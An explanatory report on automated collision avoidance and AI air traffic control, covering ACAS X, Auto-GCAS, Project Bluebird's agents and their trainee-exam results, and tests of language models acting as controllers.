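| 4 | **23** / 27.8 | **16.2** / 16.3 | **5.9** / 11.4 |

When the aircraft are at the same height with four turns left, waiting has the lowest expected penalty, even though they are on course to collide. They may drift apart on their own, and there is still time to act if they don't. The real table has a similar region in which the program waits until it is clearer which aircraft will end up above the other. If the penalty for a collision were 10,000 instead of 1,000, the program would order the climb with four turns left, but it would also give more unnecessary orders. The designers of ACAS X spent 15 months adjusting the balance between safety and unwanted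 alarms.

In flight, the equipment looks up the costs and picks the action with the lowest cost. Because its sensors are imperfect, it weights the entries by how likely each state is. If two turns remain and the aircraft are equally likely to be at the same height or two steps apart, waiting costs (110 + 2.5)/2 = 56.25 on average and climbing costs (60 + 10)/2 = 35, so the equipment orders a climb. It also adds costs during the flight for matters that the table leaves out, such as avoiding descents near the ground.

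### Neural networks and formal proof

A table with finer steps takes up more memory on board, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its values in a more compact form. Engineers can inspect a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for all the situations between the entries, and a small error could change an instruction to climb into one to descend.

One remedy is formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a given range instead of testing samples. For example, a verification tool can check that the network always selects an upward order when both aircraft are flying level and the other aircraft is below. The collision avoidance networks were among the first test problems for this kind of proof, and according to Katz and colleagues, the work helped start a research field that now covers other safety-critical systems.

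The proofs show what the network outputs, but they do not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision, which also depends on the pilots, the sensors and the other aircraft. Other researchers have modelled the whole encounter mathematically, but their proofs hold only under assumptions about how everyone behaves. The logic in the international standard for airliners uses the table, so the networks have mattered more to verification research than to aircraft in service.

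### Which versions are in use

ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV Introduction of ACAS Xa Xo* added ACAS Xa, the airliner version, to international standards from November 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) then allowed large civil aeroplanes to carry it in place of TCAS II version 7.1. The table shows the status of the ACAS X family in April 2025, when EUROCONTROL last reviewed all of it.

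| Version | Intended for | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | Large aircraft, as the successor to TCAS II | Approved in Europe since March 2025 |
| ACAS Xo | Special operations such as close parallel approaches | Approved in Europe, but without operating rules |
| ACAS Xu | Unmanned aircraft | Standard published in 2020; not approved in Europe |
| ACAS sXu | Small unmanned aircraft | Standard published in 2022; not approved in Europe |
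| ACAS Xr | Helicopters | Standard in preparation |
| ACAS Xp | Light aircraft | Possible future version |

Even after approval, EUROCONTROL could not say when the first aircraft equipped with it would fly in Europe, because some components still needed approval and manufacturers had not confirmed when they would supply the equipment. Some airliners may have switched since, but there were 25,000 aircraft to convert, so most almost certainly still use TCAS.

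### Equipment that flies the manoeuvre itself

An advisory works only if the pilots follow it, and they sometimes do the reverse. A study of French airspace in 2004 and 2005 found 15 cases in which pilots did the opposite of what the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" required. It meant that they should climb or descend more slowly, but its wording did not make this clear. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off".

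Airbus lets the autopilot fly the advisory. Pilots can leave the autopilot on and check that the vertical speed moves into the range the advisory requires. The autopilot starts the manoeuvre within 3 to 5 seconds, and has to start sooner if it will pull more gently. All A350s and A380s have the function, as do A320-family aircraft built since February 2017 and A330s built since April 2012. In September 2021, about a third of the A320s and A330s in service were using it. EUROCONTROL writes that the function performs at least as well as pilots do by design, but this is a requirement, not a measured result. In April 2025, the function did not yet work with ACAS Xa.

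Fighter aircraft have a stronger form of automation against a different danger, hitting the ground. A pilot who turns hard can black out and be unable to respond to a warning. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, cite research putting the resulting incapacitation at 28 seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain, takes over the controls if a crash is imminent and pulls up. The US Air Force introduced it on the F-16 in November 2014, and by 2019 it had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft.

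That is better evidence than a simulation, because each case was a real aircraft about to crash. But it does not give a success rate without a count of the crashes that the equipment failed to prevent. Altunkaya and Özkol tested a new design in 850 simulated dives, and it avoided the ground in 849. The result is promising, but it cannot be added to the F-16's record because the design has not flown.

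### Unwanted activations

A program that takes control of a fighter while the pilot is awake and flying low on purpose could ruin an attack or lead the pilot to switch the program off. Designers therefore want it to act as late and as hard as possible. Altunkaya and Özkol define an intervention as nuisance-free if the aircraft, at its lowest point, just touches a preset safety margin above the terrain and at least one control is at its permitted limit. An earlier or gentler recovery would interrupt a pilot who could still have pulled up unaided.

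Suppose a fighter is diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots and can pull out at five times the force of gravity. It is losing nearly 600 feet a second, and the pull-out takes about 1,600 feet. With a small safety margin, the program can wait until the jet is about 3 seconds from the ground. By then almost no manoeuvre the pilot might have planned would avoid a crash, so false alarms should be rare. The automatic pull-out must not injure the pilot, overstress the aircraft or send it out of control, and the pilot must be able to override it.

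An airliner cannot manoeuvre like that with passengers aboard, so TCAS has to act much earlier, on a less certain prediction. Most of its advisories come when an aircraft is within 2,000 feet of the level where it will stop climbing or descending. Suppose a jet is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute to a level 1,000 feet below a cruising aircraft, and will pass under it in about half a minute. When the jet is 1,750 feet below, it would reach the other aircraft's height in 35 seconds if it kept climbing, so TCAS can issue an advisory. TCAS has no access to the autopilot's settings, so its prediction does not include the jet levelling off after another 750 feet.

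If the jet slows its climb to 1,500 feet a minute for the last 1,000 feet, as international guidance recommends, the 35-second threshold is reached at a gap of 875 feet. The jet levels off before the gap gets that small, so there is no advisory. Many Airbus aircraft now make this adjustment automatically after a traffic warning. ACAS X also reduces unwanted advisories by waiting when the risk is low. Pilots must still obey every advisory, because they cannot reliably tell at the time which ones are unnecessary.

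### From two aircraft to a whole sector

Regulators accept these programs partly because they choose among so few actions. TCAS can only command changes in vertical speed, and Auto-GCAS can only command a recovery from a dive. Each has one purpose and predicts less than a minute ahead. If the prediction is right, doing nothing will probably lead to a crash, so even an imperfect manoeuvre is usually better.

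Such a small problem can also be analyzed unusually thoroughly. For ACAS X, a computer calculated the best action for every state in the table. Engineers used nine months of radar data from across much of the United States to build statistical models of how aircraft meet, then used the models to simulate large numbers of encounters. They used machine learning to search for the most likely ways the logic could fail. Test crews flew 279 scripted encounters, and airline pilots then used ACAS Xa for nine months of ordinary flying, which revealed further faults. Even with these advantages, 16 years passed between the first funding and European approval.

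The same analysis cannot be done for a sector. If each aircraft could be in only 1,000 distinguishable states, two aircraft would have a million combined states and 15 would have 10⁴⁵. With ten possible instructions for each aircraft, a computer would have to compare 10¹⁵ combinations of instructions for 15 aircraft in every combined state. No computer can fill in such a table, so a program for a sector has to estimate good actions from a tiny sample of the possible situations.

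Splitting the problem into pairs of aircraft helps a controller less than it helps a collision avoidance system on board one aircraft. When several aircraft threaten its own, ACAS X scores each possible action against each threat separately and chooses the action whose worst score is least bad. This works because it chooses for a single aircraft. A controller with 15 aircraft has 105 pairs, and turning one aircraft changes 14 of them.

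A controller's aims in an emergency are also harder to quantify than those of ACAS X, which has to balance the risk of collision against unwanted alarms. The controller might have to decide how much delay to 30 other flights is acceptable to land a sick passenger two minutes sooner, or whether to send an aircraft with smoke aboard to a nearer but shorter runway. The five quantities that ACAS X uses do not include smoke, fuel or the crew's state of mind.

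An automated controller also cannot rely on TCAS to make up for its mistakes. International rules require controllers to keep aircraft apart as if none had collision avoidance equipment, so the program would have to be safe enough without TCAS.

Some decisions in air traffic control are nearly as simple as those TCAS makes. Deciding whether a truck may cross a runway involves two possible answers, one main aim and looking about a minute ahead, and refusing does little harm. Engineers could analyse a program that only blocked unsafe crossings in much the same way as ACAS X, provided it received reliable information about which aircraft had clearance to land.

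## Programs that choose instructions for aircraft

A controller can give one aircraft about 1,400 combinations of heading and level, and a pair of aircraft about two million, if headings are in 5-degree steps and levels are every 1,000 feet between 20,000 and 40,000 feet. No program can check every combination for all the aircraft in a busy sector. Developers have tried rules copied from controllers, searches through possible plans, and learning by trial and error. These methods can give different solutions to the same conflict.

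### A climb across another aircraft's path

Suppose an eastbound jet is cruising at 34,000 feet, and a northbound jet at 30,000 feet has to climb to 36,000 feet before it leaves the sector. Both fly at 480 knots, and in four minutes both will reach the point where their paths cross. They will be less than 5 miles apart for the 27 seconds before and after that moment, and during that time they need 1,000 feet of vertical separation.

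The most efficient instruction clears the northbound jet straight to 36,000 feet. Whether that is safe depends on how fast it climbs:

| Climb rate | Northbound jet's height when the two are 5 miles apart | Its height at the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet a minute | 2,000 feet above the other jet | 2,000 feet above |
| 1,500 feet a minute | 1,300 feet above | 2,000 feet above |
| 1,200 feet a minute | 300 feet above | 800 feet above |
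| 1,000 feet a minute | 400 feet below | The same height |

A heavy airliner can easily climb at the slow rate in the last row, and the controller doesn't know its exact weight. A cautious controller would therefore clear the northbound jet to 33,000 feet and let it finish climbing after the two have passed. That takes a second radio call and burns more fuel, but the jets still pass 1,000 feet apart if the radio fails. The controller could also turn the eastbound jet 15 degrees to the right, which would take it 5.9 miles behind the other, but if the radio then failed, the eastbound jet would be flying away from its route.

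### NASA's layered design

In the 2000s Heinz Erzberger, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, and his colleagues designed a system that would send clearances to aircraft by data link without a controller working out each one. It had two separate layers on the ground. One of them, a strategic resolver, dealt with conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead. It took a manoeuvre from a list modelled on controllers' practice, calculated the aircraft's whole path, including the return to its route, and checked that path for conflicts with other traffic. If it found one, it tried another manoeuvre.

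The short-range layer handled conflicts only two or three minutes away. It used simpler predictions and its own software, so a fault in the resolver would not disable it too. It looked only for a climb, descent or turn that would keep the aircraft apart, rather than an efficient path.

In the example, the resolver might clear the northbound jet straight to 36,000 feet because its model predicts a climb of 2,000 feet a minute. If the jet climbs at only 1,000, it will still be at 32,000 feet after two minutes. The short-range layer could then order it to stop at 33,000 feet, provided the pilots act within the next minute. If that failed, TCAS would be the last defence.

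The design never went into service, but it remains a good way to handle conflicts that leave no time for careful planning, which later programs also face. Its two layers were not fully independent, because both needed correct aircraft positions and a working link to the crew.

### Hawk: rules from controllers

Project Bluebird, the British research programme, has developed five mature AI controllers, which it calls agents. Its agent Hawk works through a decision tree of rules. The developers drew the rules from interviews with human controllers, training materials and instructors' comments on how Hawk handled practice exercises. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart. Another is meant to shorten each aircraft's path and the time it spends below its cruising level.

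In the crossing conflict, the safety rules would mark the eastbound jet as a risk and could clear the northbound one to 33,000 feet. Once the two had passed each other, the efficiency rules would clear the northbound jet to resume its climb. This is close to what a controller would do, and it takes little computation.

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* that Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance. That can cause trouble if a third aircraft is due to cross at 33,000 feet a few minutes later. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of reactive rules in general, because a standard manoeuvre can resolve one conflict and create a worse one further on.

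Procter and colleagues had controllers watch Hawk in a simulated sector and comment aloud. In one case, Hawk treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a risk. The controllers disagreed because the aircraft was only 12 knots faster and would gain just one mile every five minutes. In another, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that the controllers would have let resume its own navigation. These are mistakes of judgement, not safety, but needless instructions take up radio time that an emergency may require.

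### Falcon: searching for efficient plans

Falcon describes each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints with a level at each one. If two aircraft have three waypoints each, and each waypoint has two map coordinates and a level, the plan for both consists of 18 numbers. Falcon improves these numbers with an evolutionary algorithm:

1. It generates a batch of plans by making random changes to its current best guess.
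2. It scores each plan on safety, on efficiency and on whether the aircraft leave the sector where they should.
3. It moves its guess towards the plans with the best scores, and adjusts the size and direction of the next random changes to favour what worked.
4. It repeats this until the plans are good enough or time runs out.

When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon first searches for the aircraft's most efficient path. It then finds the other aircraft that constrain this path, and the aircraft that constrain those, and plans for the group together. It can therefore allow for the third aircraft at 33,000 feet that Hawk might miss.

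The program's answer to the crossing conflict would depend heavily on how it scores plans. If it assumes a climb of 2,000 feet a minute and counts any gap over 1,000 feet as safe, the straight climb to 36,000 feet scores best. It would choose the step at 33,000 feet only if the scoring penalised plans that fail when an aircraft climbs slowly. Carvell and colleagues found that Falcon tended towards highly optimised paths instead of the orderly, repeatable techniques that instructors teach. Falcon displays its complete plans, but the controllers in Procter and colleagues' sessions found them harder to interpret than Hawk's single clearances.

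### Mallard: simulating a plan before using it

Kent and colleagues designed Mallard to test every plan in a simulation before giving any instruction. Earlier NASA programs also combined controllers' rules with simulation, but were used to study procedures in advance, not to choose instructions.

Mallard is for airspace that does not yet exist everywhere, in which aircraft follow satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane on either side. The two outer lanes are 7 miles apart. Since the navigation standard keeps each aircraft within a mile of its lane, two aircraft in opposite outer lanes stay at least 5 miles apart. This reduces the choice of headings to a choice of lanes. Mallard repeats the following cycle every few seconds:

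1. It gives each aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic.
2. It simulates the plans up to an hour ahead, with variations in wind, aircraft performance and pilots' delays. It also simulates 15 minutes in which nobody receives another instruction.
3. It takes the earliest predicted conflict and classifies it by the two aircraft's vertical movement, their relative direction and their relative speed, which gives 36 classes.
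4. It tries a strategy from a ranked list for that class, such as a change of level or lane, and simulates the whole sector again.
5. If new conflicts appear, it tries to resolve those too. After three successive fixes without a safe plan, it goes back and tries the next strategy.
6. It accepts the first plan that is safe for every aircraft.

In the example, the slow climbs in step 2 would reveal the danger in the straight climb. Mallard could then add a stop at 33,000 feet. It would make the rest of the climb depend on a condition, such as the aircraft having passed each other with at least 5 miles between them, so the plan would remain valid if the wind changed their timing. The simulation with no further instructions would confirm that the northbound jet could safely stay at 33,000 feet.

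Of the three agents, Mallard has the design that best fits how controllers ensure separation, but the least evidence behind it. Controllers who reviewed its logic found it broadly familiar, and Mallard resolved conflicts in a few simple exercises, but it had not taken the full trainee exam when Kent and colleagues wrote.

Mallard also assumes that aircraft comply with their clearances and that there is no severe weather or system failure, which excludes most emergencies. If its search fails, it sends both conflicting aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts a human controller. An airliner that loses cabin pressure and dives through five occupied levels could easily create more conflicts than three successive fixes can resolve, so Mallard might fall back on this measure just as the controller was also trying to help the crew.

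### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program practises in a simulator and learns which actions lead to good results. Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, describe the environment that Bluebird provides for this. It supplies three things:

- The state includes each aircraft's position, height, heading, speed and current clearances, as well as the wind forecast.
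- The actions are 11 types of clearance, including headings, levels, speeds and direct routes to a waypoint.
- The reward is a score that can combine losses of separation, fuel use, exit conditions and the number of clearances.

A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

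Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The number α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. A sector has too many states for a complete table like the one in ACAS X, so a neural network estimates the values from the states encountered during training.

Suppose the designers subtract 1 point for each clearance, 2 for the delay at 33,000 feet, and 1,000 for a loss of separation. The stepped climb scores −4. The straight climb scores −1 when it succeeds, but if 1 practice run in 200 ends in a loss of separation, it averages −6, so the program should learn to use the step. If every simulated jet climbs at exactly 2,000 feet a minute, however, the straight climb never fails and the program learns to use it every time. Pepper and colleagues built random variation into their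 simulated aircraft partly for this reason.

Learning takes many thousands of simulated hours. Bluebird's simulator runs one sector at about 50 times real time, so 10,000 hours of practice take about eight days on one copy.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning treats each aircraft as a separate decision-maker, usually with the same trained network. Each decision-maker chooses an action using information about its own aircraft and its neighbours. With 15 aircraft and ten options each, the network compares 150 options instead of the 10¹⁵ combinations in a joint decision. But separate choices can clash. In the crossing conflict, the northbound jet might level off at 33,000 feet just as the eastbound one descends to the same level. Shared rewards can discourage such clashes, but they don't rule them out as firmly as the TCAS rule about which aircraft chooses first. Training is also less stable,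 because the other aircraft change their behaviour as they learn.

Kent and colleagues add that learned controllers often make constant small changes to headings or speeds, which would overload the radio and the pilots. Researchers have developed a way to combine these changes into single instructions. A larger weakness is that many of the programs learn in simplified airspace. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026), for example, describes an agent that changes speed and heading to reach a target while avoiding closed zones, and leaves more realistic traffic for later work.

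Controllers may also reject a safe solution that looks strange to them. In the MAHALO project, European researchers trained a system to detect and resolve en route conflicts. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers were more open to the system when its solutions matched their own preferences, and did not want to rely on its output without inspecting it first. In an emergency, they may not have time to inspect it.

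### Language models that separate drones

Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, tested whether a language model could make the same kind of decision. They simulated delivery drones over Frisco, Texas, on routes that cross and merge. For each drone, the model received a written description of its speed, its distance to the next waypoint and the two closest drones ahead. It output "accelerate", "hold" or "decelerate".

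The researchers wrote a set of fixed rules and recorded about 38,000 decisions the rules produced. They then trained two versions of a small model, Qwen-Math-7B. One learned to copy the decisions directly. The other produced four answers to each description, and training made the answers that scored above the average of the four more likely. On new examples, the original model matched the rules 27% of the time, the copying version 88% and the version trained on scores 53%.

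The model then controlled ten drones in each simulation, and the fixed rules controlled the rest. The table shows the number of near mid-air collisions involving at least one of the model's drones, averaged over ten runs of each layout.

| Layout | Original model | Trained by copying | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| B | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Training helped a lot, but even with the best version, between 23% and 48% of drones failed to finish without a near collision. Sharifi and colleagues left a comparison with purely rule-based control for future work, so the experiment doesn't show that the model adds anything to the rules it copied.

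The original model needed about 0.2 seconds per drone to give a very short answer, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones, so thirty drones would take about 6 seconds. Better hardware would reduce this time, and larger models might choose better instructions, but longer reasoning would use up some of the time saved.

The result also transfers poorly to airliners, because these drones can slow to a stop. In the crossing conflict, one jet would have to slow by nearly 100 knots to pass 5 miles from the other, a very large change at cruising height. A controller would change a level or heading instead, which the drone model did not allow.

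### The trainee exam

Most of these programs have been tested only on exercises that their own developers designed. Hawk and Falcon have also been tested on a version of the first simulator exam for trainee controllers at NATS. Trainees reach this exam after about five months. They practise on some 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and the agents could use the same exercises without limit. Like trainees, the agents had no access to the exam exercises beforehand.

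Each agent controlled aircraft in three 30-minute simulations. An instructor watched each simulation, graded four areas of competence on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and gave written reasons. A certified assessor then considered all the reports and judged each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent had to be satisfactory in every area to pass. There was no fixed pass mark, so the assessor could excuse an isolated slip but fail a repeated fault.

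Such grades are useful only if instructors broadly agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means two instructors ranked the runs in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both were far higher than randomly shuffled scores produced, and instructors were as consistent when grading agents as when grading people. This agreement is enough to tell good runs from poor ones, though two instructors could differ over a borderline case.

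| Agent and date | Safety | Planning | Controlling | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Falcon passed coordination because its search treats the agreed exit conditions as a requirement. Hawk missed exit levels three times in January, once by enough to involve two other sectors. Its developers then changed the rules to give exit levels more priority, identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. In August every aircraft reached its exit level, and the assessor found that Hawk planned consistently.

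Hawk improved quickly, going from failing every area of the exam to failing only one after seven months of revision. But that area, safety, matters most, and the exam comes early in a controller's training. In November 2026, Procter and colleagues reported that controllers still often judged both agents to fall short of good controlling. These findings are preliminary and come from observation sessions, not another exam.

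### Keeping separation and ensuring it

Both agents failed on safety without letting aircraft get too close. The assessor's summary for Falcon recorded no loss of separation but several situations in which safety "was not ensured". The summary for Hawk recorded one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, although the aircraft stayed apart. Carvell and colleagues do not say which of Hawk's two attempts this summary describes.

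In the crossing conflict, for example, suppose an agent clears the northbound jet straight to 36,000 feet and the jet happens to climb at 2,000 feet a minute. The two aircraft pass 2,000 feet apart, so a computer that counts losses of separation would record none. An instructor would still mark the clearance down, because a slower climb could have caused a collision.

If each of the six failures in 90 minutes left a pair of aircraft dependent on another instruction for three minutes, and no two overlapped, some pair was waiting for an instruction a fifth of the time. A radio failure like the one at Newark in 2025 would then have had a one in five chance of starting during one of those periods. Not every pair left waiting would have lost separation, but an agent that leaves aircraft in this position would be less safe during a communications failure than its record of clean runs suggests.

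Developers can correct this without making the agent faster. They can require each clearance to stay safe under a range of climb rates, delays and radio failures, as Mallard's simulations do. But a program that requires safety under every possible variation may find no acceptable clearance in busy traffic, so designers have to decide which variations are likely enough to include.

### Speed and planning depth

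Computers are often much faster than people at checking a single pair of aircraft, but planning for a whole sector is harder. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade association for air traffic providers, Richard Cannon of NATS gave an example from Bluebird's first exam. He said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent, which he did not name, could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent responded quickly but sometimes struggled with long-term planning and teamwork, and it failed as a result.

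Cannon blamed processing power and the efficiency of the code, not the agent's method. That may be right, and faster computers will help. But the amount of work in this kind of search can grow much faster than the traffic. Suppose Mallard has five strategies for each conflict and every one creates a new conflict. With up to three successive fixes, it may have to run

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

simulations of the sector. Allowing a fourth fix raises the total to 781. At a tenth of a second per simulation, that is 16 seconds for three fixes and 78 seconds for four. A computer five times faster would therefore gain only about one more fix in the same time. Most searches should end much sooner, because Mallard accepts the first safe plan, but an emergency in busy traffic is when long chains of conflicts are most likely.

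The simulations could also be too slow. At 50 times real time, one hour of traffic in a single sector takes 72 seconds to simulate, but Mallard is meant to repeat its cycle every few seconds. Kent and colleagues give no timings. Mallard would presumably need a much lighter simulation than the full digital twin, a shorter look-ahead or many processors in parallel, which they list as future work.

The 1-second decision in the earlier time budget is therefore realistic for comparing a clearance with those already in force or applying a rule like Hawk's, but optimistic for producing a new plan for 15 aircraft. A trained neural network can avoid some of the trade-off because most of its computing is done during training, so it produces an answer quickly. However, the answer is less reliable when the situation differs from those in its training.

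Erzberger's layers suggest a compromise. A fast program can first issue a simple instruction that keeps aircraft safe for a few minutes, such as to stop climbing, while a slower one works out how to get all the aircraft to their exits. In the crossing conflict, stopping at 33,000 feet removes the deadline. This works only if a safe holding action exists. An aircraft that is on fire or has no engine power cannot wait at its present level for a better plan.

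### What the exam left out

The exam probably contained no emergencies. NATS keeps the exercises secret, but the published list of objectives includes none. The list covers aircraft that catch up with, cross or meet one another. It also requires candidates to react properly to situations that could become unsafe, which can happen in ordinary traffic. Pepper and colleagues write that someone still has to set up events such as radio failures and cabin decompressions by hand in the digital twin.

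The agents also skipped parts of the work that human trainees have to do:

- They sent clearances as text through a software connection, so they did not have to speak clearly or correct a pilot's readback.
- They could send several instructions at once, which a voice frequency does not allow.
- They did not have to handle aircraft without a working transponder. The simulator gave every aircraft one.
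- They did not negotiate with neighbouring sectors. The exercises fixed the handover agreements in advance, and every exit level was meant to be achievable.
- They did not face the part of the assessment on human factors.

The testers could also switch off the wind if an agent couldn't handle it. These simplifications make sense for a first exam because they let researchers study conflict resolution separately, but several of them remove what makes an emergency difficult. A controller helping a damaged aircraft may have to question its crew, find another sector that will accept it at an unplanned height, and speak to six other aircraft one after another. A satisfactory grade for planning gives little information about how an agent would handle these tasks.

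### The planned shadow trial

Bluebird planned to go beyond exercises in 2026 with a shadow trial on live traffic. According to Karp and Iannotta, an agent would use flight data from the control centre at Swanwick to direct simulated copies of the aircraft. The data would leave the centre through a one-way connection, so nothing the agent did could reach a real cockpit. Researchers would then compare the agent's decisions with those of the controllers on duty.

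In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, the most advanced agent at the time controlled the airspace from 20,000 to 30,000 feet above London, while human controllers handled the layer above and commented on its work. The controllers' comments helped the developers correct unrealistic features of the simulation, such as aircraft entering a sector in the wrong place. The Turing Institute called the results "promising" but gave no measurements.

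It is unclear whether the live shadow trial took place. The company news for autumn 2026 on NATS's *Investor Centre* page includes a Royal Aeronautical Society award for Project Bluebird, but nothing about the trial. The partners may have postponed it or run it without announcing it. There is no public result to compare with the exam grades.

Even a successful trial would not fully test how the agent handles emergencies. Real crews follow the human controller, so the simulated traffic diverges from the real traffic as soon as the agent gives a different instruction. For a routine climb, the simulation can estimate what would have happened. But if a crew reports smoke and the agent asks how many minutes they can stay in the air, the recording contains an answer only if the human controller asked the same question.

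## Helping an aircraft in distress

The programs in the trainee exam controlled aircraft that flew normally and obeyed every clearance. An aircraft in distress may do neither, and its crew may be too busy to explain why. Suppose a twin-engined airliner takes off north from Washington's Reagan National Airport and its right engine fails at 1,000 feet. A second jet is waiting on the runway behind it, and a third is four miles from landing. The airliner can still climb, but only slowly, and its crew will want to land within perhaps 20 minutes.

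Because many controllers rarely face an emergency, EUROCONTROL (2003) recommended half-day training sessions and checklists. DFS, the German air traffic provider, pioneered a checklist called ASSIST, and several other European providers have adopted it. The table lists the six ASSIST steps, taken from SKYbrary's *Guidelines for Dealing with Unusual/Emergency Situations in ATC*, and what a program would need to carry them out.

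| Step | What the controller does | What a program would need |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | Confirms the call and gets the crew to set the right transponder code | To recognise an emergency in free speech and know which aircraft is calling |
| Separate | Moves other traffic away and gives the aircraft room to manoeuvre | A range of paths that the aircraft might fly |
| Silence | Stops non-urgent calls, or puts the emergency on its own frequency | A second frequency, and a way to tell which calls are urgent |
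| Inform | Tells the supervisor, neighbouring units and the airport | Links to people outside the sector, and authority to use them |
| Support | Offers runways, weather and other routes | The current state of every runway within reach |
| Time | Lets the crew think | A judgement of which questions can wait, and for how long |

The program can clear the frequency for an aircraft in distress by moving the other aircraft to a new frequency one by one. With eight to move, this takes 72 seconds, at 6 seconds for each instruction and 3 for each readback. A single call asking them all to stay off the frequency is much quicker, but the program then has no voice channel for controlling them.

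A program that asks questions whenever it is uncertain may handle the last step poorly, because each question takes a pilot's attention away from the aircraft. A better design would give every question a deadline. The program needs an answer almost at once on whether the airliner can hold its height, because that affects the traffic below. The choice of runway can wait a few minutes, and the number of people on board, which rescue crews want to know, can wait longer.

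### Understanding the call

A crew in distress should begin with "Mayday", but controllers often hear something like "We've lost No.2", according to SKYbrary's *Engine Failure* (2025). A controller who had just seen the airliner stop climbing properly would understand that its No.2 engine had failed. A program that had only the words might take them to mean that the crew had lost sight of the aircraft second in the landing order, so it should check the words against the airliner's track, which would show the climb rate dropping seconds before the call.

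The program must also hear the words correctly. Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N,

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number missing, I the number added and N the number that the speaker actually said. If a program gets 5% of words wrong and its errors are independent, it transcribes a 20-word distress call perfectly only 36% of the time. At 1% the figure is 82%. Many of the errors would be harmless, but one in a call sign or a heading could send an instruction to the wrong aircraft or in the wrong direction. The error rate for those items matters more than the overall rate.

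Speech recognition is difficult on air traffic control radio. The sound quality is poor, pilots talk fast, and some start speaking before they have fully pressed the transmit button. Pilots in one sector may speak with a dozen accents in an hour. Stress changes the speed and pitch of a voice, and an oxygen mask muffles it. In an emergency, these problems tend to occur together, with alarms sounding in the background, so accuracy measured on routine traffic would probably overstate accuracy on distress calls.

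A program can reduce the risk by repeating its interpretation of the call, for example "engine failure, returning to the airport", so that the crew can correct it. It can also treat any possible distress call as real until further information rules that out. Holding the second jet on the runway for a minute does little harm if the program has misheard.

### Nine language models on a routine flight

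Once the program has transcribed a pilot's call, it has to choose a reply. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the radio calls from a real sightseeing flight around San Francisco Bay. The pilot of a small Cessna had 36 exchanges with several towers and an approach control room. The researchers transcribed the recording by hand, so the test did not cover noise or accents. Each model received the pilot's calls one at a time and answered as the controller. The pilot's next call came from the transcript, whatever instruction the model had just given.

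The researchers wrote five sets of instructions. The shortest assigned the role in a few lines, and the longest was a script of required answers. They ran each set with and without a transcript of another flight as an example. They also varied the conversation history, which contained either the model's own earlier replies or those of the real controllers. Three runs of each combination produced 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

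Another model, GPT-5.5, graded 4,500 of the replies from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score of the nine.

| Quality | Average of the nine models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the call sign | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Conciseness | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Safety | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Operational correctness | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Overall | 2.3 | 3.1 |

The models sounded like controllers but often gave the wrong instruction. One told an aircraft still in the air to taxi. The grades may be too high, because GPT-5.5 graded only the 25 replies in each configuration that most resembled the real controller's. However, a human expert who regraded 180 replies scored them about 0.8 higher overall. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, so this was not an independent check, but both scored correctness lowest.

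Ghazanfari and colleagues also compared the models' wording with the real controller's, using ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts share the same words in the same order. A score of 1 means identical wording. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the example flight and the real controllers' replies in its history, scored 0.31. ROUGE-L is a weak measure of competence because a controller can often give a correct instruction in several ways.

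Part of the problem was that the models had no live traffic, weather or airport reports. When the pilot asked to practise landings at Hayward, for example, the real controller warned of flocks of birds on both runways, which no model could have known about. A program connected to such data might do much better, although this experiment cannot show how much.

Mistakes also built up over the conversation, mainly with the longest script. With that script and the example flight, the average ROUGE-L score was 0.159 when the history contained the model's own replies and 0.224 when it contained the real controllers' replies. With the shortest instructions, the choice of history made no difference. In one conversation, a model answered "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand the aircraft over to Hayward's tower. The script partly caused this, because it prescribed "Roger" as the answer to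 that call. With the real controllers' replies in the history, the model gave the correct handover despite the script.

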